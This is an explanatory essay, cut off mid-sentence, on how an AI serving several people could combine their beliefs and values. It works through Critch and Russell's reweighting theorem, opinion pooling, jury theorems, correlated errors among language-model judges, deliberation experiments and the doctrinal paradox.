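Alice's expected utility is itself a sum over the things the robot might observe. For each observation *o*, it includes the probability she gives to *o*, multiplied by the utility she would expect after *o*. Since the robot can choose a different action for each observation, it maximises the whole sum by choosing, once it has observed *o*, the action *a* that maximises

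$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A\mid o,a]+w_B\,P_B(o)\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B\mid o,a]$$

In effect, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10, and giving it to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

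The same rule applies to longer histories, where *P_A(o)* is the probability Alice gave to everything the AI has observed, given the actions it took. If the principals share all their beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for learning from evidence. The AI behaves as if a coin toss had decided which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are accurate and only her utility counts, and in the other the same goes for Bob. Critch calls the coin a fiction and acknowledges that people often consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" in this way.

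The mixture does no harm for Ana and Ben because they value the same outcomes. The AI maximises their shared utility using a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, the average of 0.7 and 0.2 is 0.45, so it refuses the medical question. If one comparable answer then proves safe, Ana's and Ben's weights become 7 to 2, the average rises to about 0.59, and the AI answers the next question. This update reflects what the AI has learned about medicine, but when people want different things, the same update also gives more weight to the wishes of whoever predicted better.

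### How people lose their influence

Suppose one person gave each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and another gave each 0.4. If they began with equal weights, the ratio of their weights is now (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. In the cake example, one person gets everything if the ratio is above 2 to 1.

Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time would be lucky to have ten successes in a row. If her estimate is accurate, she will typically be right about 30 times in 50, so the ratio will take about 50 observations to reach 58 to 1. After 100, it will be above 3,000 to 1. Small errors also add up. If events happen 60% of the time and one person says 60% while another says 55%, the ratio after 1,000 observations will typically be about 160 to 1 in favor of the first person. An AI system might make that many observations in a day.

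In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule as it moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach the first of two goals and believes that its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach the second goal and believes that one move in five slips. On a lake where moves always succeeded, the agent started towards the second goal. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards the first goal. On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so her weight fell permanently to zero.

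The agent behaved as designed, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that anyone should adopt it. Economists had already found a similar effect in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine who survives in the economy in the long run, regardless of how much they need or enjoy the goods.

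Reducing people's influence for predicting badly is hard to justify when they were merely misinformed. Once Bob has seen the red cake, he agrees with Alice about its colour, and he likes cake as much as ever. But her influence still outweighs his by 9 to 1 in every later decision, unless he predicts something better than she does. A patient who distrusts an AI's medical answers because a newspaper misreported a trial would similarly lose influence over how much harm patients should risk, even though the newspaper did not mislead him about that.

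Someone who never agreed to such a policy has a stronger complaint than Bob, who accepted it because he expected to win. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the law already deals with agents who serve several principals and can require a trustee to treat beneficiaries impartially. A trustee who favoured whichever beneficiary had best predicted the stock market would struggle to meet that duty without everyone's consent.

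A designer could limit the damage by setting a minimum weight for each person. If the ratio of their weights could never exceed 3 to 2, the robot would always split the cake, which would protect the loser but deprive both principals of a bet they wanted. Economists consider similar limits on markets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank markets when beliefs differ, including markets that restrict borrowing or trading.

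### What the principals know and what they report

The theorem assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. If Ben doubts the AI's medical answers because he has read a report on their failures, Ana should want to see the report before she bets against him. She might even give up some control over the AI to see it, a kind of trade that Critch leaves to future work. The rule therefore suits two governments that have compared their evidence at length better than it suits raters who have never met.

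In practice, a developer also has to find out what the principals believe, and they may have reason to lie. Say the robot starts with equal weights and Alice claims to be only 54% sure the cake is red. If it is red, the robot weights her 0.54 to Bob's 0.10, which is still enough for it to give her the whole cake. If it is green, the weights are 0.46 to 0.90, so she has just over a third of the total and the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18, though he could misreport his beliefs in the same way.

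| Expected utility (Alice, Bob) | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 54% green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 54% red | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice gains 2 by understating her confidence, whatever Bob reports, and the same is true for Bob. If both do it, the robot always splits the cake and they lose the advantage of the bet. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems and adds that principals may exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

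*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of this problem in which people misrepresent their preferences. An AI watches several people work, infers what each wants, and then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that almost any such procedure gives somebody a reason to mislead the AI, unless it considers only two outcomes or lets one person decide. The paper also found that, when the AI infers preferences in one common way, a person could quickly compute which misleading behaviour would benefit them most.

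People have less reason to mislead the AI when their own work matters to them, because they then lose something by faking a preference. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when voters cared as much about the direct consequences of their own choice as about the result. Principals could similarly stake something of their own on each prediction. But the stake would have to be worth more to them than what they could gain by steering the AI, which might be a lot if the AI were powerful.

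### Is a bet a gain?

Even with honest principals, it is doubtful that the bet makes them better off. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from it, or 54 together, but the robot can produce a total of only 40 by splitting the cake or 30 by giving it to one person. The bet therefore produces 10 less than sharing, whatever the colour.

Gilboa and colleagues accept trade based on different tastes but not trade based on incompatible beliefs, yet they show that the same equations can describe both. Swapping an apple for a banana and betting on the price of oil can therefore both be Pareto-optimal. The Critch-Russell theorem compares policies only by each principal's expected utility, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of gain.

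The cake bet fails the no-betting test because no shared belief would make both principals prefer it. Alice prefers the bet to sharing only if she thinks the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3.

A deal that spreads risk can pass the test. Gilboa and colleagues describe an inventor who is 90% sure that her company will succeed and an investor who thinks the chance is 30%. He is willing to risk $1 million for half the profit, and she is glad to share the risk. The deal passes because both would also accept it if they shared her estimate. A shared AI could offer its principals such deals and still refuse pure bets. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who do not reason with exact probabilities.

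Failing the test means only that unanimous support is no reason to prefer the bet. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and call some bets harmful. In their example, two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, disagreed about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure that it wasn't. They bet $100 and agreed to cut the pillow open, with the winner paying $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

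Brunnermeier and colleagues propose evaluating each option under every weighted average of the people's beliefs, using the same average for everyone. If an option is worse than another under all of these averages, an observer can reject it without knowing whose beliefs are right. When each person's utility counts equally, the cake bet is worse than sharing by this standard, because its total utility is 30 instead of 40 under any belief.

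That comparison adds Alice's utility to Bob's, but the objection holds without doing so. Alice believes the cake is 90% likely to be red, so by her belief the bet gives her an expected utility of 27 and Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour and draw lots, with a 75% chance of giving Alice the whole cake and a 25% chance of splitting it. Alice would then expect 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5, and Bob would expect 0.25 × 20 = 5. By her belief, both would do better than with the bet. By Bob's belief, both would do better with the reverse lottery, in which he has the 75% chance of getting the whole cake.

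Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is paternalistic, since it overrides what people want given their own beliefs. They also require the observer to know that some of those beliefs are distorted.

Paternalism is easier to defend when someone bets on other people's behalf. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine a person claiming the right to act on her own beliefs, but not a pension fund claiming the right to gamble on behalf of its members. A developer who chooses a policy for millions of users is more like the fund.

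### When the alternative is no shared system

Critch replies that even if the bet is not a real gain, people who dislike the terms of a shared AI may refuse to build it, and then it does not matter whose values it should have served. He is most concerned about two nations deciding whether to develop a very powerful system together. If they cannot agree on a policy, each may build its own system, and the resulting race would leave both less time to make their systems safe.

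Suppose that Alice and Bob each expect 22 from a robot of their own. They will reject a shared robot that always splits the cake, because each expects only 20 from it, but they will accept one that settles their bet, because each expects 27. Suppose also that separate robots would in fact get in each other's way and give each person only 10, for a total of 20. An observer who thinks the bet is a mistake would still prefer the shared robot that settles it, which gives a total of 30, to separate robots, although always splitting the cake would give 40.

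This is a good reason to let principals bet when the alternative is dangerous and they will not cooperate otherwise. But they must still keep the agreement after one of them loses. Critch and Russell attach this condition to their suggestion that contracts could make such bets explicit, and Desai and colleagues examined how the agent's behaviour would look to the losing side. On the lake where moves always succeeded, the second principal's expectations fell sharply once the agent turned away from her goal. On the slippery lake, the first principal's chances ended with the first slip. A nation that lost its influence over a powerful AI in this way might withdraw or try to sabotage the system, so a policy that looked attractive during negotiations could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. Guaranteeing each principal a minimum weight would give the loser a reason to stay in the agreement.

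The theorem also does not determine what weights the principals should start with. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is also Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, treats whose interests take precedence as partly a question of governance that technical methods alone cannot resolve. Unlike nations that can build their own systems, most chatbot users cannot bargain over the weights. A developer who reduced these users' influence whenever they predicted badly could not claim that they had agreed to the bet.

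## How do the rules for combining beliefs differ from the rules for combining values?

If an AI combines beliefs and values separately, a person who forecasts badly can lose influence over the group's estimates but keep her full say over its goals. The AI can also use different rules for beliefs and values.

Ed, Fay and Gita all share Ana's values. A safe answer to the medical question is worth 10 to them, an unsafe one −10 and a refusal 0. Ed and Fay each put the chance that the answer is safe at 0.4, and Gita puts it at 0.9. Each person therefore wants an answer only if they put that chance above 0.5, so they vote two to one for refusing.

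### Pooling probabilities

The vote records only whether each person's probability is above or below 0.5. *Opinion pooling* combines the probabilities. Its simplest form, linear pooling, is the weighted average that Gilboa and colleagues derived from the restricted Pareto principle.

With equal weights, the group's probability is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.567. Answering then has an expected utility of +1.33, so the AI should answer. (Because the three share the same values, this is also the average of their own expected utilities, which are −2, −2 and +8.)

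Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of that person's weight. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_0(s)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(s)^{v_i}}{\sum_t \prod_i p_i(t)^{v_i}}$$

Here *pᵢ(s)* is the probability that person *i* gives to state *s*, and the weights *vᵢ* add up to 1. For "safe", the product is (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9)^(1/3), or about 0.524. For "unsafe", it is (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.330. Dividing 0.524 by the sum of the two products gives a group probability of 0.61 for "safe", which makes the expected utility +2.27.

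The geometric figure is higher because it depends on odds, and Gita's odds are 9 to 1 in favour while Ed's and Fay's are only 3 to 2 against. This makes geometric pooling much more sensitive to extreme opinions. If Gita said 0.99 instead of 0.9, the linear figure would rise to 0.60 and the geometric one to 0.78. If she said 1, the geometric figure would also be 1, whatever Ed and Fay thought, because anyone with a positive weight can rule out a possibility for the whole group by giving it zero probability.

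Both rules use only the probabilities that people report. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group should combine its members' evidence instead. In the paper's example, Ahmed has seen a coin land heads 30 times in 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Each puts the chance of heads at 0.3, so any average of the two is also 0.3. Together they have seen 33 heads in 110 tosses if their tosses were different, but only 30 in 100 if Beatrice's ten were among Ahmed's hundred. The amount of evidence determines how far a new result should move their estimate. If their tosses were different, ten more heads in a row would bring the combined frequency to 43 in 120, or 0.36. With Beatrice's tosses alone, it would be 13 in 20, or 0.65.

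Suppose Ed, Fay and Gita each began at even odds and then saw independent evidence. The method of Babic and colleagues amounts to multiplying their updated odds, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 9 = 4, or a probability of 0.8. If Ed and Fay had read the same report, that report should count only once, and the odds would be 2/3 × 9 = 6.

| Method | Chance the answer is safe | Expected utility of answering | Decision |
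|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | none | none | refuse |
| Linear pooling | 0.57 | +1.3 | answer |
| Geometric pooling | 0.61 | +2.3 | answer |
| Multiplied odds, all evidence independent | 0.80 | +6.0 | answer |
| Multiplied odds, Ed and Fay share a report | 0.86 | +7.1 | answer |

Averaging people's probabilities never gives a result more confident than the group's most confident member, even when their combined evidence justifies more confidence. If two people each start at 0.5 and reach 0.7 on independent evidence, together they have reason to believe the claim with a probability of about 0.84, but their average is 0.7.

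### Track records, juries and shared mistakes

All these calculations give Gita's forecast the same weight as each of the others. Under linear pooling, the AI would refuse if her weight were below 20%, so a developer has good reason to check how her earlier forecasts turned out.

For yes-or-no votes, Bayes' rule determines how much a voter's track record should count. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start, a voter is right with probability *p* whichever answer is correct, and voters' errors are independent. Her vote then multiplies the odds of the answer she supports by *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9. If five people who are each right 60% of the time all vote the other way, together they multiply the odds of their answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the one more accurate voter should narrowly outweigh all five.

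A group of mediocre voters can still do well if it is large enough. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first and simplest jury theorem, which concerns a majority vote between two options. If *n* voters (an odd number) are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

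If each person has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 73% in a group of nine and about 98% in a group of 101. This pattern, described by Condorcet's jury theorem, depends on each person being right more than half the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong. The theorem also requires independence. If 1,000 people all repeat a newspaper report that is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time.

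Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and reject the conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Under premises they consider defensible, they prove that large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups.

Shared mistakes can make the majority vote of a panel of language models much less accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Allowing for some pairs being harder than others, the models' majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was actually right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%).

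Kohli converts the correlation between errors into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Averaging the nine judges reduces random error only as much as averaging 2.18 independent judges would. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

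Unanimity among the models was also weaker evidence than it would have been among independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 9% of these, while independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each paired models from different companies. Weighting the models by accuracy also helped little, raising the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

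Some of the models' shared mistakes may have been human ones, since the correct answers were set by majority opinion. But the nine judges were also worth only about two independent votes on a test with fixed right answers. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That is probably too high, because scoring people against their own majority hides any mistake that most of them make. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may share fewer errors. A developer who replaces annotators with a panel of models should measure how many independent votes the panel is worth before giving much weight to the models' agreement.

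### What it takes to agree

Ed, Fay and Gita could also talk until they agree, which would leave no differences to pool. A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to imply that this would work. Suppose two people started with the same probabilities for everything (a *common prior*) and updated on different evidence by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal.

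The two people who drew balls from an urn show how this can happen without anyone describing their evidence. If one says that an even number of white balls is 10% likely and the other says 90%, each can work out that one of them drew a white ball and the other a black one. The number of white balls is therefore odd, so both lower their probability of an even number to zero.

The two people at the urn know its contents and each other's reasoning exactly. Real people rarely share a prior, so Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates the cost of agreement without one. In this model, *N* agents, human or artificial, consider *M* objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents agree once their expected scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε, with a probability of failure below δ. In the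 worst case, they have to exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however clever they are. Going from 3 people to 300 multiplies this minimum by 10,000. Nayebi also shows that fully rational agents can always agree within a number of messages on the order of

$$M N^2 D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where *D* is the largest number of possible states for any objective. The first term is the cost of constructing a common prior. The second, which extends a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is the cost of reaching agreement from there. Only the first depends on how many states there are, and it can be enormous, because a situation with 20 relevant yes-or-no facts has over a million possible states. For one natural class of methods, Nayebi proves that this dependence on *D* is unavoidable.

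Nayebi presents the results as limits on giving an AI "all human values" and recommends seeking consensus on a small set of objectives. However, the agents in the model all score any given state the same way and disagree only about which state they are in. The bounds therefore measure how much communication agents need to agree on facts. Ana and Carla would score an unsafe answer differently even if they knew everything about the medicines, so neither Aumann's theorem nor any number of messages in Nayebi's model would get them to agree on a score.

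### Combining values

No track record can show whether Ana or Carla weighs the harm correctly. The jury theorem and weighting voters by accuracy both assume a correct answer that somebody can eventually check. A person who believes in moral facts might want to listen more to good moral judges, but she would need a way to identify them that did not rely on her own values.

Unequal weights can still make sense for values if they reflect what people stand to lose. Brandl notes that unequal weights can account for outcomes that have far-reaching consequences for some people and minor ones for others, but that choosing the weights is a difficult ethical problem.

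A developer should also treat correlation differently, discounting duplicated evidence but not duplicated interests. If Ed and Fay both based their 0.4 on the same newspaper article, counting both beliefs counts the article twice. But if they both dread an unsafe answer because the same parents raised them, an unsafe answer still hurts both of them.

To add up utilities she also needs a common unit. Brandl's rule takes one from relative utilitarianism, the 0-to-1 rescaling for which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic argument in 1999:

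$$\tilde u_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}$$

If each person's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Ana gives an unsafe answer 0, a refusal 0.5 and a safe answer 1. Carla, who puts the harm at 30, gives them 0, 0.75 and 1. Suppose both accept that the answer is safe with probability 0.65. On the original scale, answering is worth +3 to Ana and −4 to Carla, so the AI should refuse. After rescaling, answering is worth 0.65 to each. Compared with a refusal, Ana gains 0.15 and Carla loses 0.10, so the AI should answer. Carla's original scale covers 40 points and Ana's only 20, so rescaling halves the influence of Carla's losses relative to Ana's gains.

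Dhillon and Mertens argue that the scale should cover the best and worst things that could happen to each person, within the limits of feasibility and justice, not just the outcomes of the decision at hand. If both women's scales ran from −100 to 100, rescaling would divide all their utilities by 200, and the AI would refuse again. This is a better measure, but a developer would need to know much more about her users than how they feel about one chatbot answer.

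### Staying consistent as evidence arrives

A group should update its probabilities when it learns a fact, but its values do not change. With linear pooling, the result can depend on whether the group averages its probabilities before or after updating them. Suppose a cautious reviewer flags 60% of safe answers and 80% of unsafe ones, and flags the medical answer. If the developer first averages Ed, Fay and Gita's estimates that the answer is safe, Bayes' rule lowers the average from 0.567 to 0.495, so the AI refuses. If the three update first, their estimates become 0.33, 0.33 and 0.87, which average 0.513, so the AI answers.

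Geometric pooling gives 0.54 in either order because the group's odds are a weighted product of its members' odds, with weights that sum to 1. The flag multiplies each member's odds by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so it multiplies the group's odds by 0.75 too.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, turned this advantage into a theorem about groups that have both beliefs and values. It assumes that the group maximises expected utility, and adds three conditions:

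- When everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that fact.
- When all members have identical beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
- Small changes in the members' preferences never cause a jump in the group's.

If there are at least three possible states, the only rules that meet these conditions pool beliefs geometrically and, as in Harsanyi's theorem, pool values linearly.

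The weights can depend on the members' values but not on their beliefs. Dietrich observes that a group could pool values geometrically and stay consistent over time, but this would drastically violate the Pareto principle.

The theorem does not cover Ed, Fay and Gita's example, which has only two states, safe and unsafe. Dietrich's first condition concerns facts that rule out states, and ruling out one of two states leaves everybody certain of the other under any pooling rule. The reviewer's flag makes one state less likely but does not rule it out. Geometric pooling is also consistent with this kind of evidence, though Dietrich notes that other reasonable rules are too.

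Dietrich illustrates the problem with another version of the duel, in which the second man does not mind dying and might have a superior weapon. Under linear pooling, the group at first prefers peace. Its initial probabilities imply that it should switch to the duel if it learns that there is no such weapon, because the duel would then be worth about +0.08. But when both men learn this and the group averages their new beliefs, it values the duel at −0.19 and still prefers peace. A group like this cannot carry out its own plans, and someone could manipulate it by delaying information.

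Linear pooling can avoid the inconsistency if the group reweights its members by how well they predicted the evidence, as the AI in the previous section did for its principals. Ed and Fay considered a flag more likely than Gita did (72% against 62%), so they gain weight, and the reweighted average of the updated estimates is again 0.495. Dietrich's theorem excludes this method because it assumes that the group's preferences depend only on what its members think now, while the new weights depend on what they predicted earlier.

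Brandl obtains ordinary averages by starting from a different requirement. Suppose a group is indifferent between two options, and a member who did not care about anything comes to prefer one of them. If her new beliefs give the outcomes of both options the same probabilities as the group's did, the group must now share her preference. Brandl also requires that when no member cares about anything, the group does not either. Together, these conditions imply the restricted Pareto principle, which requires the group to respect agreed probabilities.

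Geometric pooling can break the restricted principle. Suppose two people put the chance of a safe answer at 0.5. One gives a mild interaction 0.4 and a strong one 0.1, and the other reverses these numbers. If the developer asks only about "safe" and "unsafe", geometric pooling gives 0.5 for "safe". If she lists the two interactions separately, it gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.56, although both people still say 0.5. Linear pooling gives 0.5 in both cases. Dietrich acknowledges this strength, but adds that people often revise their own estimates when someone lists the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling is less stable in practice. He also conjectures that a continuous rule can satisfy his conditions and the restricted principle together only if it takes all the group's beliefs from one member.

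Dietrich is willing to override an agreed probability because people can agree on it for conflicting reasons. Some might expect Brexit to harm the economy because they think government advisers said so and were telling the truth. Others might expect harm because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken.

Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, introduced complementary ignorance as an objection that applies to linear pooling. Brandl gives a clear example, though it counts against his own rule. Two people think three horses are equally likely to win a race. One then learns privately that horse 1 cannot run, and the other learns privately that horse 2 cannot run.

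| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear pooling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pooling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Horse 3 is certain to win, and only geometric pooling gives that result. But it does so only if the two people give a probability for each horse. If they are asked only whether horse 3 will win, both say 0.5, and either rule gives 0.5 too. Brandl replies that the two could tell each other what they know, since they both want to pick the winner, and that not every disagreement comes from private information. The duellists, for example, may just be overconfident.

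Geometric pooling is more attractive when raters have reliable private information and the developer can list the possibilities in detail. Linear pooling is safer when a rater might wrongly call an outcome impossible, because one such mistake cannot decide the result. Letting raters exchange reasons before giving their estimates can help under both rules.

### Deliberation among language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language models benefit from such exchanges. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model first answered alone, and then the group exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to reach a consensus.

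In one task, the models estimated how many discs were in a jar from 14 photographs. The average of a group's initial estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and its consensus after deliberation by about 2.5. In another, they forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Pooled consensus forecasts beat pooled independent ones on 31 of them and were about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Deliberation also brought the models' ratings of 100 machine-learning papers closer to human reviewers' verdicts, although those verdicts are a less certain standard than a count of discs.

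Three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking to each other on the jar and the papers, the two tasks where the researchers tried this. The best single model also beat the mixed group on all three tasks. Google's model was best on the jar and the football, and Anthropic's was best on the papers, so a developer who didn't have the models' track records on a task would not have known which to trust.

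Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, examined questions on which people's values differ. Groups of five models discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including health care, climate policy and begging. The models rated arguments and ranked policies before and after the discussion. Flechtner measured the average distance between two group members' answers and compared it with the results from the human assemblies.

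| | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 |
| Models with a basic prompt | 6.56 | 6.93 |
| Models with detailed norms of deliberation | 6.51 | 6.77 |

People moved closer together, while the models moved slightly further apart. Flechtner also measured whether members who agreed about the arguments agreed to the same extent about the policies. This match improved by about 0.03 among the models with the detailed prompt, compared with 0.10 among people. The models improved most on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on some ethically contested questions, including one about a policy on begging.

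The contrast between the experiments is suggestive, but it may not come from the difference between facts and values, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used three different models and told them to reach a consensus. Most of Flechtner's groups were copies of one model, and each member gave its own answers at the end. Groups of copies gained nothing from deliberation in the other experiment either, but copying is not the whole explanation, because Flechtner's mixed groups followed the same pattern. The increase in spread was also only 4% to 6%.

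A wider spread is not necessarily a worse result, because people can understand each other better and still want different things. The bigger problem for a developer who hopes to replace raters with models is that the models' initial views were only about a third as varied as people's. When Flechtner gave models profiles based on real participants, their initial spread rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but deliberation still did not make their policy rankings fit their arguments better. Discussion among different models may improve an estimate of whether two medicines interact, but the models' opinions on how much risk is acceptable are a poor substitute for asking the people who will bear it.

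## Should a group vote on the reasons or on the conclusion?

Opinion pooling needs probabilities, but courts, committees and many annotators give only yes-or-no answers. A group that votes this way can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives the judges these views:

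| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But the majority accepts both conditions for liability and also holds that the defendant is not liable.

In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, now called the *doctrinal paradox*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had pointed out a similar one in 1837. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting (see the next section).

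The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and the court derives its verdict from the results, which make the defendant liable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges vote only on liability. They find the defendant not liable, and the court takes no position on the reasons.

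A neutral compromise, such as choosing the consistent set of findings that differs least from the judges' own, may not settle the verdict. *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Rothe and Selker, 2017) applies this idea to a bribery case with the same pattern of votes, and the three judges' positions tie for first place.

The paradox has the same structure as Condorcet's voting cycle. In the earlier example, three people ranked the AI's possible responses ABC, BCA and CAB. If they vote on each comparison, a majority votes that A is better than B and that B is better than C, but also that A is not better than C. The first two results imply that A is better than C, just as a contract and a breach imply liability.

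*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) reports how often the two procedures would disagree in a large group. If every combination of individual opinions is equally likely, they disagree 25% of the time. Each premise then has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win about a quarter of the time, but the conclusion loses because only about a quarter of the members accept both premises. If every distribution of opinion is equally likely, the figure is 12.5%. Under the same two assumptions, voting cycles over three options (Condorcet's paradox) occur 8.8% and 6.25% of the time, respectively. Real opinions are not random, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that the discursive dilemma deserves at least as much attention as Condorcet's paradox.

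### A rule with a fact and a value

Ana, Ben and Carla disagree in the same pattern as the judges. Suppose a developer decides that the AI should answer the medical question if and only if two premises hold. The factual premise is that at least 6 in 10 such answers are safe to act on. The value premise is that an answer with a 6 in 10 chance of being safe is worth giving.

| | At least 6 in 10 are safe? | Worth giving at 6 in 10? | Should the AI answer? |
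|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Carla | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

These answers follow from their earlier estimates of safety (0.7 for Ana and Carla, 0.2 for Ben) and the chances they require (0.5 for Ana and Ben, 0.75 for Carla). The AI answers if the three vote on the premises but refuses if they vote on the conclusion.

Combining beliefs and values separately can give a different result from the premise-based procedure. If the developer averages the three people's probabilities and utilities, the chance of safety is 0.53, a safe answer is worth 10 and an unsafe one −16.7. Answering then has an expected utility of −2.4, so the AI should refuse. If Ben's estimate were 0.49 instead of 0.2, the average chance would rise to 0.63 and answering would have an expected utility of +0.1. But his votes would not change, so the premise-based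 procedure would give the same result in both cases.

Medians give a different result from averages. The median estimate of safety is 0.7 and the median chance that people require is 0.5, so the AI should answer. *How groups make good decisions* (2026), an article from the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, describes recent work by List and the economist Franz Dietrich, who found that the median resists outliers, is harder to manipulate than other rules and is accurate under certain assumptions. If Ben lowered his estimate from 0.2 to zero, the median would not move. This helps when he is exaggerating, but the median also does not reflect how much more harm Carla fears than the others do.

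### Which procedure is right more often?

When every premise is factual, the conclusion has a right answer, and we can ask which procedure is more likely to reach it. Suppose two medicines are safe together if and only if neither slows the other's breakdown and they do not both thin the blood. Three reviewers each have a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise, and their errors are independent across reviewers and premises.

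The majority is right about a single premise with probability

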